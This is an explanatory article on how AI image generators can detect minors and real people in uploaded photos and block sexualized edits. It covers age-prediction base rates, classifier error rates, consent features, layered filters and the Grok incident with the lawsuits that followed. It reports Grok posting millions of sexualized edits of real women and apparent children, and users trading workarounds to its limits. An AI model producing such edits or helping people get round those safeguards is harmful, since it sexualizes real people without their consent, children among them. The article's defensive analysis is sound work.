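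Other generators have no accounts. Craiyon, for example, opened in 2022 as a free website where anyone could type a description and get a picture without signing up. The operator of such a site has no birth date or history from which to estimate a user's age. It could require a selfie from each visitor, but that is a lot to ask of someone who wants an ordinary picture, so it makes more sense to apply the rules for minors to everyone.

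### How much to trust a flag

Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts and minors hold 1,000 of them. Its age predictor flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These numbers are invented.

The predictor flags 900 minors and 450 adults, so two thirds of the flagged accounts belong to minors. It is right at least nine times in ten for both groups, but there are nine times as many adults as minors, so even a small error rate among adults produces many false flags. On a service for professional designers, where only 2% of accounts might belong to minors, about 27% of the same predictor's flags would be correct. In a test with equal numbers of minors and adults, about 95% would be correct, so a company that quotes only the test result makes the predictor look much more reliable than it would be on services like these.

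In the original example, 8,650 accounts remain unflagged, and minors hold 100 of them, a little over 1%. Suppose an unflagged user uploads a photo and says it shows "a girl in my class", and that 5% of minors and 0.1% of adults ever make such a remark. We would expect it from 5 of the 100 unflagged minors and 8 or 9 of the 8,550 unflagged adults, so the chance that this user is a minor is about 37%.

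One remark has raised the estimated probability that the user is a minor from about 1% to more than a third, but the user is still more likely to be an adult. If the predictor had already flagged the account, the same remark would raise the estimate to about 99%.

The calculation assumes that the remark is new information. A predictor that uses conversation topics may already have counted similar remarks, and the minors it missed may be the ones who seldom mention school. The ratio of 50 would then be too high. If it were 10, the estimate for the unflagged user would be only about 10%. People who ask for sexual edits may also differ in age from the service's other users, and a company should measure this instead of relying on its overall figures.

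### Evidence from the conversation

A company should still consider clues to age in what users say, because an account-level age prediction may be weeks old, while these clues come with the request. On a service without accounts, they may be the only evidence of age. But searching conversations for them is a form of profiling, so this is easier to justify when a request is risky than in every chat.

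Some clues that a user is a minor are stronger than others. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, used an AI model to pick out Reddit posts that teenagers had probably written. The model's instructions classed a stated age, high school attendance and parental control as strong clues, and mentions of classmates, homework or exams as moderate ones. Slang or a dramatic tone was not enough by itself. Neither was a single moderate clue, so "a girl in my class" would not have identified the writer as a teenager on its own.

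A remark about school or classmates may also come from an adult. A teacher may mention the girls in her class, a father may ask about his daughter's school, and a 30-year-old may recall his own school days. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to address this problem. It must support its judgment with words from the current conversation and link each clue to the speaker. It ignores school memories, quoted material and facts about other people.

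On 1,665 test dialogues in Chinese, this scored about six percentage points higher than asking a similar model directly, on a measure that penalizes both missed minors and false alarms. AI had generated the dialogues, and half of them represented minors, so the system's flags would be less reliable on an ordinary service. Zhang and colleagues' system records a user as not a minor when it lacks evidence, but they point out that this doesn't verify that the user is an adult. A company that copies the design should keep "unknown" as a separate answer.

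None of this helps much against deliberate lies. A man who wants sexual images of a teenage girl might claim to be her classmate, especially if he expects a company to go easier on a 15-year-old. To remove that incentive, the company can let the claim change the tone of the message he sees, but it shouldn't let the claim loosen the block or erase the record of his attempt.

### The dispute over age checks

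One argument against stricter checks is that a company can't find the minors without checking the adults too. Millions of people would have to show their faces or documents to use a general-purpose tool, and some adults whom ChatGPT misclassified already object to doing so. Persona and the app stores promise to store less data, which would reduce the loss of privacy, but people would still have to trust them to do it. Requiring a parent to approve every app could also limit teenagers' access to help, because a teenager with a problem at home may have to ask permission from the person causing it.

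A federal judge blocked the Texas law before its planned start in January 2026, and it took effect only after another ruling lifted the injunction. Critics said its definition of an app store was so broad that the law could apply whenever Amazon sells a Kindle book, according to Bloomberg Government's *Developers Worry About Compliance With Texas App Store Law* (2025). Small software firms worried about the cost of complying.

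Child-safety advocates reply that the gentler methods don't work well enough. Fowler, who works with Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, says OpenAI must identify teenagers much faster or require stronger checks before letting people in. In *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?*, Roussel (2026) argues that companies should back up behavioral prediction with verifiable age checks. His company sells identity checks, but the 12% figure supports his point that prediction alone misses many minors.

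Much of the disagreement over age checks depends on what a service offers adults. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" with erotic content but postponed it in March 2026. In a product like that, every minor the system mistakes for an adult gets material he shouldn't have, so there is a good case for a strong age check before giving users access. The case is much weaker for a generator that refuses to make sexual images of real people for anyone. A 14-year-old who gets past its age check still can't make the picture. If the check keeps him out, he can turn to a nudify app that doesn't check his age, and the company loses its chance to refuse him and tell him why.

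For the second kind of generator, a birth date, any available app-store age signal and the user's own remarks are probably enough to start with. A company can reserve selfie and document checks for adults who want something it withholds from minors.

### Which decisions need an age

A company needs no age estimate to refuse a sexual edit of a real child's photo or to count repeated attempts. It also needs none to show a message that a 15-year-old can understand, because the same message does an adult no harm. For other steps, the evidence should be stronger when a mistake would do more harm. Moving an account to teen settings causes an adult some inconvenience, but he can reverse it through an appeal, so a flag that is right two times in three may be good enough. A notice to a parent is much harder to take back, so it needs a confirmed age or an account that the parent has already linked.

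The user in the invented example has a 37% chance of being a minor, so he should get the message written for everyone and perhaps the teen settings. Any human reviewer should see the estimate together with his remark about the girl in his class, because the label "adult" alone would hide a real possibility that he is a child.

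## Recognizing that the picture shows a real child

A company may never learn a user's age, but it can examine the photo the user uploads. Before its image generator changes a picture of a person, the company needs to know whether the person is real, whether they appear to be under 18, and whether they have agreed to this use of their picture.

The company should refuse any sexual request involving someone who appears to be a child, even if the child is invented or has agreed. It should also refuse sexual requests involving a real adult who hasn't agreed, and many companies refuse these even with consent. A generator that makes no sexual images of real people can therefore block a fake nude of a classmate without determining her age. Her age matters more for borderline requests, such as changing a dress into a swimsuit, because an adult might reasonably want that change in a picture of herself.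 Her age also affects what the company does after it refuses.

### Detecting a real person without identifying her

Public figures were the first real people to get specific protection from OpenAI's image tools. Its older DALL·E models had technical measures meant to prevent any picture of a public figure, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). In March 2025 the company dropped that block for adult public figures and let them opt out instead. Later that year, OpenAI temporarily blocked Martin Luther King Jr.'s likeness in its video generator Sora after users made what the company called "disrespectful depictions" of him, according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*. It acted on such videos only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). A ninth-grader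 has no estate or union to object on her behalf, and she can't opt out of a tool if she doesn't know a classmate is using it.

Software that recognizes famous faces doesn't help her either. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos from the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days and found that 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities. Earlier studies put the share at 4.7%, but they included a site that allowed only celebrities, so part of the rise comes from where the researchers looked. The 55.8% is also approximate, because the classifier that Cui and colleagues built to tell celebrities from other people was right 88% of the time on 100 test pictures. An older classifier, trained on a fixed set of famous faces, was right 68% of the time. Even a perfect celebrity classifier would not protect the people in about half of this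 material.

A company could instead check each uploaded face against a database of private people. To cover classmates, the database would need the faces of nearly every child in the country. Anyone who gained access to it could identify a child from a snapshot taken on the street, and a child can't change her face after a leak the way she could change a password. The search would also add very little, because the company doesn't need to know a child's name to refuse to make a nude image of her.

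When Meta launched its Muse Image generator in July 2026, users could tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person into a picture. The person got no notice and could prevent this only by opting out in advance, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). FOX 5 NY's *Meta Muse Image allows public Instagram photos to be used* (2026) reported that Meta excluded private accounts and users under 18. But the age exclusion could protect a 15-year-old with a public account only if Meta knew she was 15. Meta withdrew the feature three days after announcing it, according to an update to its *Introducing Muse Image* (2026).

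A generator can detect a photographed person without identifying them. Face detection software finds the parts of a picture that look like a face. Face recognition software also turns the face into a list of numbers and compares it with the numbers for faces it has stored. The generator needs only detection, so the company doesn't have to store any faces.

OpenAI built a classifier of this kind for the image generator it launched in March 2025. It labels each upload as showing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. In OpenAI's test, it found 99% of about 2,000 photorealistic people. About one in ten of the pictures it labeled as showing a photorealistic person did not show one, but that mistake does little harm if it only leads to a stricter check.

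The safest rule is to treat every photorealistic face as a real person's, even though AI can generate faces that belong to nobody. The rule would prevent an adult from making a sexual edit of an invented portrait, but that is a small loss. It should also apply when the user wants a drawing or cartoon, because other students could still recognize a girl in a cartoon made from her photo.

### Signs that the person is a peer

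The rest of the photo and the user's words may show that the person is a student or someone the user knows. These signs justify protecting that person more carefully, but nearly all of them are common in innocent requests, so on their own they are weak grounds for suspecting the user.

An uploaded photo is the best sign that a request involves a real person, but it reveals almost nothing about what the user intends. Meta promotes Muse Image for restoring old family photos, erasing a stranger from the background of a shot and trying out hairstyles, all of which start with a photo of a real person.

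A plain backdrop and stiff pose suggest a yearbook portrait of a student, although office headshots look much the same. Printed text is better evidence. In December 2026, a high school student in the "Class of 2028" is usually 16 or 17, while a college student in that class is more likely to be about 20. The people in a 1994 yearbook are now middle-aged, but they were children in the picture, so a sexual edit of it would still be a sexualized image of a child. People also edit school portraits for ordinary reasons, such as removing a watermark. Salaam (2026) warns in *The hidden risks of AI photo apps* that even this carries safeguarding risks parents should know about, but the request itself is not sexual.

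A team picture usually shows people of about the same age, so a clear age estimate for one of them helps with the others. The uniform is weaker evidence, because adults play soccer too. A school crest is stronger evidence than a plain jersey, but adults also wear school uniforms as costumes. If the wearer's age is unclear and the request is sexual, the company should assume that the picture shows a child.

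A full name that isn't famous suggests that the user has a particular private person in mind. This matters little in non-sexual requests, since people often put names on birthday cards and team posters. In a sexual request, it is a good reason to refuse, even if the user hasn't uploaded a photo and the model has no information about the person's appearance.

Words for a school relationship are better evidence of the pictured person's age than of the user's. Whether a student or a teacher writes about "a girl in my class", the girl is probably a child. The main exceptions are when the user is a college student or an adult recalling their school days. "My ex" suggests a real person who may well object, but it doesn't indicate her age.

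Several photos of one person could come from a parent making a collage or from someone trying to get a closer likeness. Software can compare the photos within a single request and then discard the result, which avoids a permanent store of faces. A series of sexual requests about different girls is more alarming, given that the Lancaster boys targeted dozens. The company can detect such a series by counting the uploads it has refused, without comparing faces.

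OpenAI combined some of these signs in the first version of Sora, in December 2024. Its classifier looked for a child in the picture and for a reference to a minor in the accompanying text, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). Sora refused to animate uploaded images that showed anyone under 18. When the user described a minor in words alone, Sora could still make the video, but with much stricter limits on sexual and violent content.

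A company shouldn't wait for several signs before it protects someone, because a boy may upload a cropped photo of a classmate without mentioning school or her name. When there are signs, though, they can correct a wrong estimate of her age. If the software estimates that a girl is 22 but the banner behind her reads "Sophomore Class", the company should rely on the banner instead of the estimate.

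### How old the person looks

Age estimation software can assess the person in an uploaded photo much as it assesses a user's selfie. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), a study of whether removing children from training data makes image models safer, describes using such software to detect children by checking whether the youngest estimated age in a picture is below 18.

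How an age estimate is converted into a label can affect who counts as a child. FairFace, one of the tools in the study, gives only an age band, so the researchers counted everyone in its 10-to-19 band as a child, including 18- and 19-year-olds. Amazon's tool gives a range, and they used its midpoint. This method would label someone with a range of 14 to 24 an adult, because the midpoint is 19, even though the range includes 14. A cautious image generator could use the bottom of the range instead. If the software can't estimate anyone's age, the company should record the age as unknown.

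In the NIST tests of age estimation, even the best software was off by more than two years on average for people aged 18 to 24. It probably does worse on party snapshots, where faces are small, turned away or altered by a beauty filter. The table shows how such errors would affect different thresholds. Its percentages are calculated, not measured from any product, on the assumption that errors average three years, follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low.

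| True age of the person pictured | Treated as a minor, bar at 18 | Bar at 21 | Bar at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 86% | 97% | over 99% |
| 16 | 70% | 91% | 99% |
| 17 | 60% | 86% | 98% |
| 20 | 30% | 60% | 91% |
| 25 | 3% | 14% | 50% |
| 30 | under 1% | 1% | 9% |

With an age threshold of 18, the software would treat four in ten 17-year-olds as adults. With a threshold of 25, it would treat nearly all 17-year-olds as minors, but also half of 25-year-olds. The argument for accepting more mislabeled adults is that they lose only an edit, while a mislabeled child may lose her protection against a sexual image that nobody can reliably take back.

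OpenAI designed its 2025 classifier to label borderline cases as children. In its test, the classifier recognized 97% of 1,113 photorealistic children but only about 78% of 919 photorealistic adults. Since it rarely failed to detect a person, it must have labeled about one in five of the adults as children. The earlier classifier for the first Sora mislabeled only 36 of 1,370 realistic adults (2.6%) as children, while recognizing 1,555 of 1,589 realistic children.

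The later classifier wasn't necessarily worse. OpenAI gave no ages for the people in either test, and 50-year-olds are much easier to classify correctly than college students. Similarly, a classifier could recognize 97% of a group of children that included many toddlers and still miss a large share of 17-year-olds, who are among the most likely victims of a high school student. A company that wants to protect classmates should measure its classifier's errors separately for each year of age from 13 to 20.

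How much a child classifier restricts adults depends on what the system blocks when the classifier returns "child." When OpenAI launched its image generator in March 2025, it banned all edits to uploaded photos of photorealistic children. A 22-year-old woman whom the classifier mistook for a child couldn't have changed even the background of her own picture. The classifier was also designed to return "child" when a photo contained both adults and children, so the ban could affect adults of any age. A couple, for example, couldn't have edited a wedding photo that included a flower girl.

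The errors may also differ between groups, as they did in the NIST tests. Adults whose ages the software tends to underestimate would have more edits blocked, and children whose ages it tends to overestimate would get less protection. OpenAI acknowledges that underestimation may affect certain racial groups.

A company can reduce the burden on adults without lowering the threshold by using the label only to block sexual and suggestive edits. The 22-year-old can then change her background and hairstyle, although the generator may refuse to put her in a bikini. She may find that insulting, but it restricts her much less than a general ban would.

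The same label is much weaker grounds for accusing the user of a crime. OpenAI says it reports CSAM, including requests for it, to NCMEC and bans the accounts involved. If the only evidence that a picture shows a child came from a threshold of 25, a person should review the case before the company reports the user or bans the account.

### What a consent check can prove

Some services ask the uploader whether the people in the photo have agreed. Sora eventually required users who uploaded photos of family and friends to attest that they had consent from everyone featured, and it applied stricter limits to pictures of children and "young-looking persons", according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Attestation may make an honest user think about whether his friend would mind, but it is almost worthless against a boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate, because he can lie.

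A stronger check is to require consent from the person whose likeness the service will use. Sora 2 launched with such a system in September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says the company blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, and restricted uploads of images showing photorealistic people. The owner of a cameo, which OpenAI later renamed a "character", could choose who could use it and withdraw permission at any time. She could also see every video that included it, even other users' unpublished drafts, which made misuse harder to hide from her.

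Sora's permissions are no longer a working model for other companies to copy. OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on April 26, 2026, and scheduled developers' access to end on September 24, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* describes a narrower system. An adult with a paid plan can record their face and voice to make an avatar for AI videos. The account owner must make the recording, no other faces may appear in the background, and Google tells users not to let minors record themselves. The feature isn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. In July 2026, Google extended it to its video editor Vids, where administrators can turn it off, according to Google's *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar* (2026).

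A live recording is fairly good evidence that the person in front of the camera took part. But it protects only people who have an avatar, and only while they are using it. Google tells users that avatars are optional and that they can still upload photos, so a classmate's photo needs the same checks as before. To protect people who never signed up, a service with a consent system must also refuse or restrict ordinary photos of them, as Sora 2 did at first.

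Consent also covers only certain uses. A girl who lets a friend put her in a video about dragons hasn't agreed to appear in a sexual one. Even withdrawing consent has limits, because deleting a Google avatar prevents new videos but leaves up those the owner has already published.

Even a perfect consent check would not justify generating sexual images of minors. Suppose a 15-year-old girl records her face, proves that the photo is of her and asks for a nude picture of herself. The company should still refuse. US federal law on CSAM makes no exception for a child who consents. The rule protects her from a decision whose consequences she may be unable to foresee or undo. A boyfriend may have pressed her into agreeing, which the generator has no way to rule out, or he may pass the picture on after they break up. A stranger who obtains it can use it to blackmail her. A parent's permission doesn't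 help, because the same harms could follow.

A girl who asks for a sexualized picture of herself needs a different response from a boy who asks for one of her. Accusing her of abusing someone would be wrong and cruel, and she may be the one who needs help.

### Two edits of one class photo

A student on the yearbook staff uploads a photo of a ninth-grade class with its teacher and asks the generator to erase a passerby behind the back row. The generator detects photographic faces, so it treats the people as real. The teacher is clearly an adult, but the youngest faces look about 14, so the generator labels the picture as showing children. It has no evidence that anyone in the class has agreed to the edit.

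If the company stopped there, it would have to refuse, as OpenAI's ban on editing children's photos required in March 2025. A better system then considers the requested change. It can allow the removal of a passerby because the edit doesn't change the students' bodies, clothes or poses, or put anyone in a sexual or humiliating situation. People often make changes like this to group photos without asking everyone in them.

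Another student uploads the same photo and asks for a sexual change to one of the girls. The generator again finds real people, apparent children and no evidence of consent, but this time it refuses because the request is sexual. It has to assess the photo and the request together, because the written request may not mention the girl's age.

OpenAI learned from outside testing of the first Sora that it needed stronger filters to stop users from turning harmless uploads into prohibited content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes newer safeguards, including one that analyzes the uploaded image and the user's instructions together to catch malicious edits. The company also checks the finished picture before showing it to the user.

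An image generator should refuse even if it misjudges the girl's age, because the request is to sexualize a real person who hasn't agreed to it. If she is tall for a ninth-grader, the software may estimate that she is 23 and ignore the classmates around her, who suggest that the estimate is wrong.

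## Blocking the image before the user sees it

When a student uploads a class photo and asks an image generator to sexualize one of the girls, the company hosting the model can stop him by checking his request, the photo, the two together, or the finished picture. Each check sometimes fails, so companies combine them.

### One request through a hosted generator

The first check covers only the text of the request. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes using a language model to judge the request before the image generator receives it. A list of forbidden words would miss slang and block a poster about breast cancer. The language model stops a boy who states plainly what he wants, but it can miss a request that sounds ordinary without the photo.

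The company also compares the upload with known abuse images. Possessing CSAM is a crime, so the company works from lists of hashes, short codes calculated from the pictures, which organizations such as NCMEC supply. With the simplest kind of hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, so companies also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone shrinks or brightens the picture. The program reports a match if the upload's perceptual hash differs only slightly from one on the list. Allowing a larger difference catches more altered copies, but also more unrelated pictures.

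In a letter to two US senators, Park (2024), an OpenAI policy executive, described two checks on uploads. OpenAI used Safer, a detection tool from Thorn, to find CSAM, and in the first half of 2024 it reported 3,252 pieces of content to NCMEC. It also compared uploads with hashes from Take It Down, except those from some customers who met "stringent requirements". If a girl has submitted the hash of a fake nude to Take It Down, a generator that uses the list can stop someone from uploading the same picture for further editing.

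Hash matching can't recognize a newly made fake nude. To detect previously unknown abuse images, companies use classifiers, which are models that learn from labeled examples to estimate how likely it is that a picture is CSAM. The company chooses the score at which it blocks an upload. A lower threshold catches more abuse images but also blocks more innocent ones, such as snapshots of toddlers in the bath. A class photo uploaded to make a fake nude passes both checks because the photo itself is legal.

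Next, the system checks the photo and the instruction together, and it should refuse the student's request at this step. If it doesn't, the model generates a picture, which may still be harmless even though the request was not. Training can also make the model worse at producing sexual images. Park wrote that OpenAI removed sexually explicit material from its training data.

A last check of the finished picture, before the user sees it, can catch a nude even if the request was innocent and the model made it by mistake. The check works better if it can compare the picture with the original photo. A picture of a girl in a swimsuit may look like an ordinary holiday snapshot, but if she was wearing a sweater in the upload, the comparison shows that the generator removed her clothes.

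### Why the photo and the instruction belong together

Separate filters for photos and text can both work as intended and still miss an abusive edit. The photo filter accepts a ninth-grader's portrait, and the text filter accepts a request to show the person in swimwear, because a clothing shop might send the same request with a picture of an adult model. Stricter filters could catch the edit only by rejecting every photo of a child or every request for swimwear.

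A joint check can also work out what the words refer to. In a class photo, an instruction to remove a jacket might mean the one hanging on a chair or the one a student is wearing. The text is the same in both cases, so a system has to examine the picture to tell them apart.

### How well OpenAI's checks work

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports a test of how much each layer contributed. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce many kinds of prohibited images, not only sexual ones, and had the model generate images from them. An automated grader identified the images that broke the rules, and OpenAI counted how many of those its checks would have caught. It tested the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before generating an image.

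| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In standard mode, the prompt check alone would have missed almost a quarter of the prohibited pictures. The image check did better, but the prompt check still caught 60 pictures that the image check missed. If the two had failed independently, about 20 pictures would have got past both. In fact 27 did, which suggests that some difficult cases tend to get past both checks. A company therefore can't assume that multiplying the two failure rates gives the combined failure rate of its system.

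Thinking mode had nearly the same result, but for different reasons. The model made far fewer prohibited pictures because OpenAI had trained it to turn bad requests into safe ones, but the checks caught a smaller share of the prohibited pictures it did make.

According to the September card for Images 2.5, the main model showed the user an unsafe image on 0.52% of adversarial sexual prompts, compared with 1.04% for a second model, called Flare, and 2.07% for Images 2.0. OpenAI doesn't state the number of sexual prompts, but all the percentages fit a set of 193, which would mean one unsafe image from the main model and four from Images 2.0. That difference was not statistically significant, so the test doesn't establish that Images 2.5 is safer.

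OpenAI's checks blocked another 89.1% of the sexual prompts, and only 10.4% led to a safe picture. By contrast, 83.1% of the violent prompts led to a safe picture. An image generator can draw a battle scene without gore, but removing the sexual content from a sexual request often leaves nothing to draw. Protection against sexual images therefore depends heavily on the blocking layers.

The card gives no separate figure for images of minors, although OpenAI says it runs several evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors". It also puts "image-based requests" and compromising depictions of real people in an "other" category, where the main model showed an unsafe image 1.64% of the time. The sexual category may therefore contain few requests that began with a photo of a real person. Neither percentage measures how often a student could get a sexualized image of a classmate.

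### What Google and SpaceX publish

Google's policy for its generative AI products prohibits CSAM and NCII. According to its documentation for developers who build on Gemini, protections against content that endangers children are always on, so an app operator can't switch them off. This matters when the operator is a small company, which may have no safety staff. Google also offers other organizations a classifier for abuse images that aren't on any hash list. Neither the policy nor the documentation gives a failure rate to compare with OpenAI's.

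SpaceX now owns the chatbot Grok, and its AI subsidiary describes a system similar to OpenAI's. The company says that "sophisticated classifiers" screen every prompt before generation and check every output afterwards, in a statement quoted in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). The statement includes no test results and no start date for these checks. Despite this similarity to OpenAI's system, Grok had the largest known failure of this kind.

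### How Grok came to undress people in public

xAI, the company that developed Grok, has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. The social platform X belongs to the same group, and Grok has a public account there. In December 2025, Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users, according to Virginia's lawsuit, which AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) describes. Users could reply to another person's photo, tag Grok and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result for anyone to see.

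*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users had asked it to undress women and children in real photos. On January 3, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from the chatbot's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards".

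Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, were one of two groups that estimated how many of the pictures were sexualized. In a set of 525,000 images from the first week of January, they used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to classify those pictures as sexual or not, and people then checked a selection. Conger and colleagues concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualized images of women.

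The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made between December 29 and January 8. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That rate implies about three million sexualized images in total. The group's figure is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children.

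The sample included 101 sexualized images of apparent children, from which the group estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the estimate is based on only 101 images, the total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone. The group also counted swimwear and underwear as sexualized, so not all of these images would meet the legal definition of CSAM. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 CSAM, which goes further than the sample supports.

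The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action From xAI* (2026) cites a third analysis, which counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day. That is reasonably close to the estimate by Conger and colleagues, which works out to about 8,300 an hour. None of these studies measured how many users were minors or knew the person in the photo.

### What the company changed

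On January 8, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but the change did not restrict what paying users could make. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

On January 14, X said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into other close-fitting garments. The restriction didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. A boy with a classmate's photo could have used either one instead of posting his request on X, where she might see it.

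If an output check had been blocking all sexualized edits of real people in early January, Grok could hardly have posted well over a million of them. Either the checks failed on an enormous scale, or the company's rules allowed much of this material. The rules probably account for a large share, because X announced its rule against revealing clothing only afterward, and even a perfect classifier lets through images it hasn't been set to block.

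### Official findings against X and xAI

After an investigation that began on January 15, Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that X and xAI had violated the country's private-sector privacy law (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA*, 2026). The companies launched the image tool in July 2025 but did not finish a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of how a product could harm people's privacy, until March 2026, according to Mondaq.

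The commissioner also judged the safeguards in place in June 2026 insufficient and recommended that the companies suspend the tool until they fixed them. According to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026), the companies disputed the findings, saying they had removed illegal content and limited what users could do. They refused to suspend the tool, and the commissioner has no power to compel or fine them.

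European regulators have not reached a decision. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation in January and by October was deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December. Vergnolle argues that EU law required X to assess the risks from Grok before the scandal, and notes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned it. One report rated the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item".

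### The lawsuits and the company's reply

In the United States, the case against Grok so far consists of allegations. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on January 16, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). A week later, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general demanded changes, including that every X user be able to decide whether Grok may edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

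Private lawsuits began the same month. The mother of one of Musk's children alleges that Grok sexualized photos of her, including some from her childhood, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). A proposed class action followed on January 23, and the three Tennessee teenagers sued in March.

Oregon and Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on November 23, 2026, the first by US states over Grok's images, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*. Both states rely on consumer protection law, arguing that the companies advertised safety measures that did not work or did not exist. The states can therefore sue over what the companies told the public without having to show that each picture was illegal.

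Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate testing before release, filters on prompts and outputs, independent evaluation, and monitoring of how users got around its limits. It also cites a rise in reports from xAI and X to the CyberTipline, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. That increase is ambiguous evidence, because a company that looks harder for abuse will also report more of it.

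Virginia's most specific allegation is that Grok's published instructions told the model to "assume good intent" and told it that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. Such an instruction conflicts with the safer rule of treating anyone of uncertain age as under 18, even though people do call adult women girls.

SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that protecting children is "non-negotiable" and blamed users who had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It says it promptly tightened its protections, keeps adjusting them, penalizes accounts and notifies law enforcement. It has also sued at least three users it accuses of making such images.

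Some users looked for workarounds to the limits, and Virginia alleges that they traded these openly. But workarounds can't explain most of the January images if users could get them by asking a public account in plain words. The company's promise is also narrow. It says that Grok's protections are meant to refuse "explicit" images of minors and real people, and a picture of a classmate in underwear may not count.

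### Swimwear, underwear and suggestive poses

A picture of a 15-year-old in a bikini is usually legal, and millions of families have one. But if a boy makes such a picture from his classmate's yearbook portrait and sends it to his friends, he has sexualized her without her consent. She has to sit in class with people who have seen it. She may get less help than the victim of a fake nude, because the police may have no crime to investigate and the picture may not break a platform's rules.

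X's January rule named bikinis as an example of revealing clothing, and Grok's later behavior shows why it is hard to judge an image by the garment. A leotard that is normal on a gymnast can be humiliating for a girl when a classmate generates an image of her wearing it. Adding more garments to a list would not capture that difference.

A better rule for children depends on how the edit changes the person. If the photo shows someone who may be under 18, the generator should refuse to remove or shrink their clothes, put them in swimwear or underwear, reshape their body or give them a suggestive pose. It should refuse even if the result would be legal, and whatever reason the user gives. To decide whom this rule protects, the generator should follow the previous section and treat photographic faces as real and uncertain ages as under 18.

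One reason to block more than the law requires is that automated checks make mistakes. Whether a picture of a partly clothed child is illegal can depend on the pose, the focus of the picture and its apparent purpose. Lawyers argue about such questions at length, but a classifier has to classify the image in seconds. If the company sets the classifier to block only illegal images, every image it wrongly allows is illegal. With a stricter rule, an image it wrongly allows is more likely to be unpleasant but legal.

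The rule would block some people with good reasons, such as a mother who wants to see a swimsuit on her daughter before buying it, or a costume designer who wants to try a dance outfit on a young performer. They would lose a convenience, but they could still look at the garment without the child in it. A classmate has no similar remedy once other students have a sexualized picture of them.

A more serious objection is that such a rule treats girls' bodies as shameful. A 16-year-old who wants to see herself in a new swimsuit hasn't done anything wrong, and a warning about sexual content could make her feel that she has. The company can reduce this harm by applying the same rule to boys and saying only that it doesn't make this kind of change to pictures of people who may be under 18. It can't make an exception for her because it can't reliably distinguish her request from one by a boy who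 has her photo.

### Sports, medical and family pictures

The rule harms ordinary users much less if the company applies it to what an edit changes rather than to how much skin the picture shows. A swim coach can then brighten a team photo, and a family can restore a faded beach snapshot, because the children wear the same clothes before and after. A filter that examines only the finished picture might block both edits.

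The output check still matters for such edits because image generators often redraw more of a photo than the user asked. A request to sharpen a beach picture could accidentally alter a child's body or swimsuit. If the system finds such a change, it can discard the result and try again without treating the user as a suspect.

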